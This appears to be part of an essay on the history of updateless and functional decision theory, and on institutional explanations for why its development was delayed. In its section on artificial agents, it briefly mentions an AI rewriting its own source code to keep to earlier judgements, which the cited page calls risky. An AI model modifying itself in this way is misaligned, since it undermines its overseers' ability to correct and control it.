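Larger and more recent evidence on peer review is mixed. Hindi (2025) describes a study by Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy of 128,950 submissions to 62 science and engineering journals. Unlike most researchers in this area, they had data on rejected manuscripts. They measured how widely each manuscript's references ranged across fields, and did the same for its title and abstract. An increase of one standard deviation in the range of references went with an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points higher, but the same increase for the title and abstract went with a rate 1.2 points lower. This penalty was smaller for manuscripts that also had wide-ranging references, and at journals that describe themselves as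 interdisciplinary. Borrowing from another field may help an author, while writing on a topic that belongs to no single field may hurt. These results are also correlations, and both are small.

The differences in careers look much larger. In *Slow convergence* (2024), Berkes, Marion and colleagues followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They ranked people by the share of references outside each paper's main discipline, using papers written around the time of the dissertation. Half of the top 1% had stopped publishing after about eight years, while it took more than twenty years for half of those between the 10th and 75th percentiles to stop. People who began with a high share also tended to become more specialised over time, which left fewer researchers to train students in interdisciplinary work.

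Berkes and colleagues counted a career as over when someone had published nothing for five years, so they can't tell whether these people preferred other work or universities didn't hire them. Poor research does not seem to be why the careers ended, because papers with more outside references were less likely to attract very few citations.

Pay may also discourage interdisciplinary careers. Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues (2020), in *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes*, found that people who had written interdisciplinary dissertations earned less in their first year after the doctorate. Among them, those who combined distant topics tended to earn more than the others in low-paying fields and less in high-paying ones.

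### Grant applications

In 2016, researchers at the Australian National University published an analysis of all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to one of Australia's national grant schemes. They adapted a measure of biodiversity to estimate how many fields a proposal spanned, how evenly it was spread across them, and how far apart they were. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding, even after the researchers accounted for its main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

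The funder responded by letting applicants identify their proposals as interdisciplinary and by recruiting assessors with experience of such work. The Australian Research Council's *Interdisciplinary projects*, a written answer to a senator, gives a 2017 success rate of 18.5% for proposals identified this way and 18.7% for all proposals. Since 59% of the funded projects were in the first group, the rate for the others must have been about 19.0%, only half a percentage point higher. This comparison isn't a replication, because applicants classified their own proposals and it covers more schemes. It can't show whether the reforms removed a penalty or the two measures pick out different proposals.

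Evidence from two European funders is mixed. *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* reports that interdisciplinary applications to the European Research Council had a lower success rate in each of the first four years of its main grants. *Not the uglier version of anyone giving fair chances to interdisciplinary research* (Information Matters, 2022) found no penalty at COST. Applicants to COST name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find suitable reviewers instead of dividing proposals among disciplinary panels. The authors suggest that this system may prevent the disadvantage, though they did not test it against panels at the same funder.

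Even if interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded, the researchers who write them may not receive less money. For example, someone who submits eight proposals with a 15% chance each would win 1.2 grants on average, compared with 1 for someone who submits five with a 20% chance each. Birkbeck's *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* reports that, across the seven UK research councils, researchers who crossed fields did better than specialists. *The evolution of research collaboration within and across disciplines in Italian Academia* reports that work across disciplines was also associated with more funding in Italy, but the researchers could not check whether that work simply cost more.

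Disciplinary funding can also support work across fields. In *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, Park, Maity and colleagues (2023) found that interdisciplinary papers funded by such grants had a strong influence within and beyond their own fields. By 2011, interviews and case studies had left a strong impression that peer reviewers disadvantaged interdisciplinary work, but *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) noted that quantitative studies had not clearly confirmed it.

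### Unusual combinations of sources

Crossing a boundary isn't the same as combining things in a new way. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a combination as new when a paper cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave a new pair more weight if the two journals had few neighbours in common, that is, if other papers rarely cited them alongside the same third journals:

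novelty = Σ (1 − similarity of the two journals), summed over the new pairs

One of their examples is a 2001 paper that showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, affects cells. It cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, including one between a journal on genes and a journal on clinical psychiatry. The paper's score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field. The discovery also suggested a possible cancer treatment.

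Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, applied the measure to 661,643 papers published in 2001. Only 11% contained a new pair of cited journals. About 96% of new pairs combined journals from different disciplines, but fewer than 8% of all cross-disciplinary pairs were new, so most work across fields combines journals that earlier papers had already combined.

They compared the most novel 1% of papers in each field with papers that had no new pairs, controlling for field, length of the reference list and number of authors. Over fifteen years, the novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1%. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of this, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance. The novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being among the least-cited 10%.

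Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were recognized late and from outside their own field. These papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first couple of years, and moved ahead only from the fourth. They had 95% higher odds of being highly cited in other fields but no clear advantage in their own, where they trailed for the first seven years. They also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower. A hiring committee that looked at recent citations and journal names would therefore undervalue them.

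Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Although it comes from one institution, the experiment is stronger evidence on whether reviewers dislike novelty itself than the citation counts, which can't separate novelty from other features of these papers.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013), an earlier and larger study of 17.9 million papers, suggests that unusual combinations do best inside otherwise familiar work. Uzzi and colleagues counted how often papers cited each pair of journals together, then shuffled the citations between papers to estimate how often the pair would occur by chance. A pair counts as unusual if it occurs less often than expected by chance, even if someone has used it before.

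They classified papers by how conventional their typical pairs were and by whether the least conventional tenth of their pairs were all unusual. The table gives the percentage of papers in each group that were among the most-cited 5% after eight years.

| Typical pairs | Without an unusual tenth | With an unusual tenth |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than most | 5.82 | 9.11 |
| Less conventional than most | 2.05 | 5.33 |

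Only about 7% of papers were in the most successful group. Of papers by three or more authors, 49.7% had an unusual tenth, compared with 36.1% of papers by one author. This fits the suggestion by Jones, who also co-wrote this study, that teams make up for narrow training. Good scientists may both write better papers and read more widely, so adding an unusual reference to an ordinary paper would not necessarily make it more influential. Both studies use journals as a stand-in for ideas, so they would miss a new argument built from familiar sources.

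### Philosophy's subfields and journals

There is much less evidence of this kind about philosophy. In 2013 the sociologist Kieran Healy mapped two decades of citations in four leading general philosophy journals. He linked two works whenever the same article cited both, and grouped works with many links in common. The groups largely matched recognised subfields and debates, so philosophers working on one topic tend to cite the same works, as specialists in any discipline do. They may still read across groups without citing what they read. Because the map contains only the works that these journals cited most, it can't show how often philosophers draw on economics or computer science.

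These journals are hard for everyone to get into. The most selective accept roughly one submission in twenty, and some accept fewer. If an author sends a paper to five such journals in turn, and each has an independent 5% chance of accepting it, the chance that one accepts it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each decision takes four months, five attempts take 20 months.

A low acceptance rate delays specialised papers too, so it is not evidence of a barrier between fields. Finding such a barrier would require comparing accepted and rejected manuscripts, as Xiang and her co-authors did for science journals. There is no good reason to assume that philosophy referees behave like physics referees, but if the same penalty of 1.2 percentage points applied at a philosophy journal that accepts 5% of submissions, it would cut an author's chance of acceptance by about a quarter.

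### Specialisation and multiple discovery

Specialisation has benefits that can outweigh these costs. Narrower training lets people reach the edge of what is known while they are still young enough to use it. In the study by Uzzi and colleagues, papers were most influential when their typical pairs of sources were more conventional than those of about 90% of papers. Berkes and colleagues found that researchers who began as specialists gained less from crossing fields than those who had crossed them from the start. Removing every boundary would therefore probably not produce more discoveries, because many people would know too little about any one subject.

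The sociologist Robert Merton gave a different reason to doubt that barriers matter much. In the 1960s he argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. He thought many apparent exceptions fit the pattern too, because people often abandon a line of work when they learn that someone else has finished it. On this view, once the parts of an idea exist and enough people care about the problem, someone will put them together even if a particular person doesn't.

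Specialisation can reduce the number of people able to find an idea that requires knowledge of two fields. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers and 2% know each field. If knowing one field makes you no more likely to know the other, 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 people know both. If narrower training halves each share to 1%, only one person does. If each of these people has a 10% chance of finding the idea in any year, the chance that nobody finds it within ten years is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, with four people and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with one. Discovery is still very likely eventually, but it may take much longer. Teams would shorten the wait if specialists in the two fields happened to meet.

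Merton's evidence also has limits. Whether two people made the same discovery depends on how closely their ideas have to match, and some well-known examples look less alike on closer inspection. A list of multiple discoveries leaves out ideas that nobody has found yet, so it can't show how long ideas usually go undiscovered.

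## Institutional explanations of the delay, tested on this case

This case involves two delays. Philosophers and economists had published ideas close to both updatelessness and logical dependence by the early 1990s, but nobody combined them in a full theory until Dai did in August 2009. Almost eleven more years passed before the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's paper on FDT. An explanation may fit one delay and not the other. If referees dislike papers by outsiders, for example, that could slow philosophers' uptake of the theory, but it wouldn't stop a philosopher from thinking of it first.

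In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, argued that theoretical discovery often suffers long and unnecessary delays. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that it can be hard to tell which cause is most to blame in a given case. We can still ask what evidence each proposed cause would produce that the others would not.

### Decision theory and metaphysics as separate specialisms

Philosophers may have neglected logical dependence because it involves two specialties. Metaphysicians study conditionals and what depends on what, while decision theorists study choice. If few people knew both subjects, few could have seen that a theory of one would help with the other.

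But several of the people who built CDT, including Stalnaker, Lewis and Allan Gibbard, worked on both conditionals and choice. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains how closely they tied the two together. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper proposed weighting each possible outcome of an act by the agent's credence that the outcome would follow if the agent performed the act. This gives causal verdicts only if the conditionals don't backtrack from the act to its causes.

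Lewis published a ranking of possible worlds that produces such conditionals in 1979, the same year he argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The ranking has four priorities, in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep as much of space and time as possible exactly as it actually is.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to merely approximate similarity.

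Suppose determinism is true, you are about to take both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. To find out what would happen if you took only the opaque box, we compare worlds in which you do.

| World in which you take one box | Violation of the laws | Part of the past that matches ours | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your brain changes just before you choose | Small | Everything up to that moment | Empty |
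| You become a different sort of person before the forecast | Small | Everything up to that change | Full |
| History differs from the beginning | None | None | Full |

The first world is closest, because a longer match with the actual past matters more than avoiding a small violation. So if you took one box, you would find it empty. The ranking also contains no world where your decision function returns something else, since mathematical facts are the same in every possible world. One philosopher supplied both the metaphysics and the argument for ignoring a replica's choice, so contact between the two subjects probably strengthened the case against Dai's idea.

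This semantics may not have been the main obstacle. Eells complained in 1982 that even if it gave causal decision theorists the right answers, it did so for the wrong reasons, and Stern agrees. If you learn that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, you can see without any view about conditionals that giving up smoking won't change your genes. Eells and the early Spohn didn't use Lewis's ranking, yet they still favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Like Lewis, they believed firmly that correlations an agent can't causally influence should not affect the choice. That conviction could have blocked logical dependence whatever semantics people used.

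If lack of contact between the two subjects caused the delay, people who worked on both should have reached logical dependence first. Horgan came fairly close in 1981 by keeping possible worlds and changing which ones count as nearest. But Williamson and Sandgren used impossible worlds to repair CDT, and Gallow, who has a detailed theory of conditionals, also defends CDT. Kocurek connected counterpossibles with FDT, but only in 2024, after others had published the theory. This evidence favours shared conviction over lack of contact as the explanation, though half a dozen authors are a small sample.

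A narrower gap may have separated people who wrote about keeping to plans from people who wrote about dependence without causation. The 1985 anthology *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* covered both subjects, with Gauthier's work on constrained maximization alongside papers on Newcomb's problem, but most later authors took up only one. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* lists Spohn's 2012 paper, Poellinger's reply to it and a 2023 paper by Hedden as work on counterfactuals that has no bearing on updatelessness.

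Citation counts could show how wide this gap was. Suppose that out of 10,000 papers on rational choice from before August 2009, 200 cite McClennen or Gauthier on plans and 300 cite the main papers on Newcomb's problem. If authors picked these references independently, about 200 × 300 / 10,000 = 6 papers would cite both. Finding only one would point to a barrier between the literatures, while finding thirty would mean that plenty of people knew both and saw no reason to combine them.

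### When causal graphs reached decision theory

Decision theorists may also have lacked a tool, the causal graph. Yudkowsky stated logical dependence by adding a node to a causal graph, and MacDermott and colleagues later used such graphs to separate logical dependence from updatelessness. Muehlhauser asked why philosophers took until 2003 to begin revising CDT in light of causal Bayes nets, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached.

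Muehlhauser's example of slow discovery dates the discovery too late, because it leaves out two earlier ones. Spohn writes in a footnote to his 2012 paper that he worked out an account of CDT and Newcomb's problem in German in the 1970s, but that other philosophers neglected it. He adds that it is very close to one that Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour published in English in 1994.

| Date | Step |
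|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Spohn's account of CDT and Newcomb's problem, in German |
| 1981 | Howard and Matheson's influence diagrams, in which some arrows show what an agent knows when acting |
| 1994 | Meek and Glymour's account, close to Spohn's |
| 2000 | Judea Pearl's *Causality*, whose "mutilated" graphs are the same as Spohn's decision graphs |
| 2003 | Spohn's first lecture on his causal argument for one-boxing |
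| 2009 | Yudkowsky's summary, with a node for the result of a computation |
| 2016 | Stern's dissertation on choice under uncertainty about causal structure |

Meek and Glymour's paper appeared sixteen years after Spohn's book, and the obvious explanation for the gap is that the book was in German. One could test this by comparing how often English-language authors cited Spohn's German and English work from the same years. If they ignored both, language wasn't the reason.

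Specialists in closely related subjects also took more than a decade to notice a conflict between causal graphs and the standard theory of conditionals. Pearl and others had been using causal models to evaluate conditionals since the late 1990s, and they generally assumed that their method fitted Lewis and Stalnaker's. In 2012 the philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that a natural extension of it does not. In an example of Pearl's, a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. To suppose that the first rifleman fires, the modeller sets that variable by hand, which cuts the arrow from the captain to the rifleman. The prisoner would then die even if the captain had not signalled. The first rifleman did in fact fire, but without the supposition, the model implies that if the captain had not signalled, nobody would have fired and the prisoner would have lived. So "if A were so, C would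 be so" can be true and A can be true while C is false, which Lewis and Stalnaker's theories rule out.

Even so, causal graphs alone did not lead people to logical dependence. Spohn had them for more than twenty-five years and describes himself as an "ardent two-boxer" for most of that time. The reason may be the causal Markov condition, an assumption that usually comes with the graphs. It holds that once you know a variable's direct causes, the variable is probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect. This implies the principle Eells relied on, that correlated variables must either influence one another or share a cause. Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus are an exception, which is why he added a node for the product. Philosophers who adopted both the graphs and the condition had no way to represent a correlation that comes from arithmetic.

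Stern's dissertation supports this reading. Stern knew the literature on conditionals, graphs and choice, and used the graphs to reach the verdicts causal decision theorists already wanted without relying on conditionals. Stern replaces Lewis's very detailed hypotheses about what depends on what with causal graphs, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. Suppose you value the pleasure of smoking at 10 and getting cancer at −1,000. You have a credence of 0.8 in a graph where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and 0.2 in one where smoking raises the risk of cancer by 10 percentage points. Smoking is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so you should abstain, but if you were certain of the first graph, you should smoke. This makes causal decision theory more practical for people who are unsure what causes what, but the theory still considers only causal dependence.

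### Rewards for academic work

Muehlhauser's own explanation was mainly about rewards. He wrote that young researchers choose topics that will get them tenure quickly, or that suit their careers and interests, and often stick with those topics out of momentum. Other people can then find valuable results with little effort if they know where to look. One of his examples was moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is right. He said that philosophers did not seriously discuss it until 1989, though the necessary ideas had existed since Jeremy Bentham's day.

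Decision theory did not fit the explanation that poor rewards cause neglect, as he pointed out himself. A workshop in September 2013 had found many easy advances, even though the field was crowded. Computer scientists used decision theory to design systems with several agents, and a philosopher could make a name through visible progress in it. If the explanation were right, the easy advances should have been in a less popular field. He ended by asking his readers for an explanation.

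Rewards could also affect which questions people ask within a field, not only which field they enter. A philosopher might have gained more from a new counterexample to EDT than from a theory that both camps would reject. If so, people with secure jobs should take more risks. Spohn did publish his reversal 36 years after his first account of CDT, but other senior philosophers, including Lewis, kept their views. A fair test would compare the work of many more philosophers before and after they got tenure.

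The discussion of Muehlhauser's essay also described an attempt to change the rewards. MIRI found it hard to write up its results in a way that would appeal to philosophers, so it offered Briggs $20,000 to do it. Briggs found the task too much work, despite having had two papers on decision theory chosen for the *Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly selection of the best articles in philosophy. A reader suggested that such difficulties might partly explain why theoretical progress is slow.

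That episode counts against explanations based on pay or training alone. Briggs had expertise in both conditionals and decision theory, and MIRI supplied the money. Someone still had to turn the forum's ideas into arguments that philosophers would accept. Schwarz reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he found this work unfinished when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. All of this concerns the delay after 2009, however, and the difficulty of writing up a theory can't explain why nobody had one to write up in 1995.

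### Steps that outsiders take

Dai has argued that universities are bad at certain kinds of discovery. He debated this with Vladimir Slepnev, who had worked on MIRI's mathematics, in the comments on an unrelated LessWrong post, *The Reality of Emergence*. Slepnev thought MIRI's research would have gone better inside academia from the beginning.

Dai replied with a comparison to Bitcoin. Academics had written hundreds of earlier papers on electronic cash, he said, but none led to a commercial success or proposed a similar design, while the few people working on the problem outside academia quickly converged on ideas like Bitcoin's. He thought decision theory was similar, since dozens of papers on the absent-minded driver had made little progress. Slepnev answered that, by the same reasoning, something must be wrong with incentives *outside* academia, because nobody there had come up with the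 absent-minded driver, and most of the prerequisites for both Bitcoin and UDT were academic.

Slepnev then suggested that each field has particular steps that only outsiders take, with academics doing the work before and after. In his view, academics had done the preliminary work for UDT and got stuck, people on LessWrong took the next step, and progress stalled because no one brought the result back to academia. Dai conceded that this might be a better description than saying academics make no progress, but he denied that work had stalled. He said that people outside academia were already making progress on the next problem, uncertainty about logic.

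Dai's most specific evidence is his own experience. Before reading Yudkowsky's posts, he assumed that CDT must improve on EDT and that the academic consensus on Newcomb's problem must be right. He therefore tried to construct an updateless theory that would take both boxes and defect against a copy. The result was much more complicated than the theory he posted in 2009. This is one person's recollection, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the delay came from a lack of contact. Dai made less progress because he had accepted the specialists' view, until he encountered people who rejected it.

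The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker. Dai had designed a digital currency, b-money, so both examples come from fields in which he was a successful outsider. We can't learn from either how many outsiders tried and failed. Suppose 50 academics each have a 1% chance of taking some step in a given decade, and 1,000 amateurs each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one academic succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the chance that at least one amateur does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An amateur is then more likely to be among the discoverers, even though each academic is ten times as likely to succeed. To check Dai's claim that outsiders achieve more per unit of work, we would also need to count the unsuccessful theories on forums and mailing lists.

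Coming from outside decision theory seems to have helped, but there is little sign that contributors had to be outside the university. Hofstadter was a cognitive scientist, Drescher a computer scientist and von Korff a physics graduate student. None specialised in decision theory, though all three had backgrounds in science or scholarship. Philosophers also contributed. Leslie gave much of the reasoning for logical dependence in 1991, and Easwaran supplied half of the 2007 sketch that came nearest to Dai's combination.

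Decision theorists outside academia also failed to read the academic literature. McClennen's book had been in print for nineteen years when Dai posted his theory. In one early forum discussion of decision theory, a participant admitted that thinking about problems was more fun than reading papers on them. The habit has lasted. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, from 2026, classifies the work of Gauthier, McClennen, Spohn and others, although its author admits to not having read any of the academic papers in full.

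This probably slowed the forum down. Dai took six months after his first post to switch from choosing single outputs to ranking whole policies, and a reader of Savage or of Meacham's draft might have ranked policies from the start. But six months is short compared with the delay before 2009, and academic work on plans would not have supplied the other half of the theory.

The two men also disagreed about what to do next. Slepnev had come to think that researchers outside academia should join academic discussions on academia's terms, as he had done at a conference in Cambridge, and ideally publish in journals. Two years after that conference, Dai looked at citations and saw no academics taking up the ideas. He thought nobody knew why academics had missed these steps, and worried that outsiders who imitated academics might miss them too.

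### Demand from the design of artificial agents

Perhaps nobody needed the theory until people began asking how to build agents that others can copy or predict. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a practical reason to want it. An AI that follows CDT or EDT would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although it would have agreed to pay if asked before the coin toss. It therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself to keep to its earlier judgement, and the page warns that such rewriting is risky. The problem is less pressing for a person with the same inconsistency, because people can't edit their own source code.

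Copying also gives disagreements about decision theory practical consequences. One defender of FDT points out that if people learned to emulate whole brains, a causal decision theorist could face a real prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves, and lose by defecting.

If demand had determined the timing, the theory should have appeared soon after people started to study programs as players. Game theorists and philosophers were doing so by the 1980s, more than twenty years before Dai's post, but they did not develop it. This may be because their programs could usually read or test each other, so ordinary causation was enough to explain why cooperation was beneficial. That would not explain why Lewis, who described replicas that exchange no information in a 1979 paper, argued for defecting against them.

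Philosophers don't usually wait for a practical need before studying a problem. They have been writing about Newcomb's problem since 1969, although Schwarz thinks the situation almost never arises in practice. So the question people asked is a more likely cause of the delay than a lack of practical use. Someone already facing two boxes asks which act is better, while someone writing a program has to decide what it should do for each observation it might make, and so chooses a policy from the start. If the program will run in several places, the programmer is also choosing what it does in all of them.

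This change of question explains the combination better than it explains updatelessness alone. McClennen and Meacham reached their rules through debates about expected utility theory and infinite sequences of choices, without trying to solve an engineering problem. Logical dependence is more closely connected to programs, since Hofstadter, Drescher and Yudkowsky all worked on how minds or machines compute.

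Dai's history complicates the story further. He reached the theory through puzzles about an observer with many copies in a large universe, and only then wrote it up as advice to an AI. In the exchange with Slepnev, he doubted that further progress in decision theory was crucial, or even helpful, for making AI safe, so he clearly had other reasons to care about the problem. Both routes involve copies, which matter as much in the puzzles about observers as in software.

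We could separate demand from the other explanations by looking at philosophers who moved into work on AI. If demand drives interest, they should take up logical dependence after they move, while colleagues with the same training who stay in philosophy should not. If they wrote about it before moving, the theory may have attracted them to AI instead. The demand explanation also predicts that interest will grow as more people build agents that run in many copies, even if journals, training and academic rewards stay the same.

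### Whether the delay was unusual

All these explanations assume the theory came late. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, disputed Muehlhauser's claim that research is inefficient. In his experience, somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he had, including some he thought quite clever. He usually made progress when a problem required several tools that were each rare in his field. One of his papers, on verifying how systems behave under random disturbances, combined a technique from optimisation, one from probability theory, and skill in replacing a hard optimisation problem with an easier one. He thought many apparent inefficiencies sacrifice a small local gain for a larger one elsewhere. Muehlhauser found this interesting but hard to measure.

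Steinhardt's experience suggests that researchers quickly use up the ideas that need a single familiar tool and leave behind those that need an unusual combination. Dai's UDT combines two ideas, each of which most specialists had either rejected or never encountered. By this reasoning, its late arrival is unsurprising and needn't reflect any fault in the institutions. Steinhardt's experience doesn't imply, though, that UDT should have come sooner or later than it did.

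Long delays also occur in fields with strong rewards. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay mentioned Bell's theorem, which shows that quantum mechanics conflicts with the natural assumption that what happens to one particle cannot affect a distant one. The proof needs only first-year college mathematics, but it came about thirty years after Einstein and two colleagues posed the underlying problem in 1935. The gap between Lewis's paper on replicas and Dai's post is also thirty years. The comparison is imperfect because most physicists at the time had little encouragement to work on the foundations of quantum mechanics, but it does show that an easy proof can go undiscovered for decades in a large and well-funded science.

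Hindsight makes such delays look worse. Another reader argued that solutions to philosophical problems seem obvious a generation or two after somebody finds them, and challenged Muehlhauser to name an easy discovery that nobody had yet made. Naming such discoveries in advance would be a much better test than listing past delays. People could write down pairs of existing ideas that seem to belong together, then record who combines them and how long it takes.

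The forum's later work comes close to testing the institutional explanations. By 2010, contributors knew that UDT had trouble with agents that learn logical facts, such as what a predictor will say, by calculation. They faced no referees, tenure committees or departmental boundaries, and many of them cared about the answer. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, written well over a decade after his original post, Dai still counted this among the theory's unsolved problems. If academic institutions had been the main obstacle, we would expect faster results from people who worked outside them, so this later problem is probably just hard.

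The original combination seems to have been easier. Dai posted it five months after Nesov described counterfactual mugging, on a forum where one-boxing was already popular and many readers wanted to know how an AI should choose. The work took longer than those five months, however. Dai had been thinking about related problems for about a decade, though by his own account he spent part of that time trying to make his theory take both boxes.
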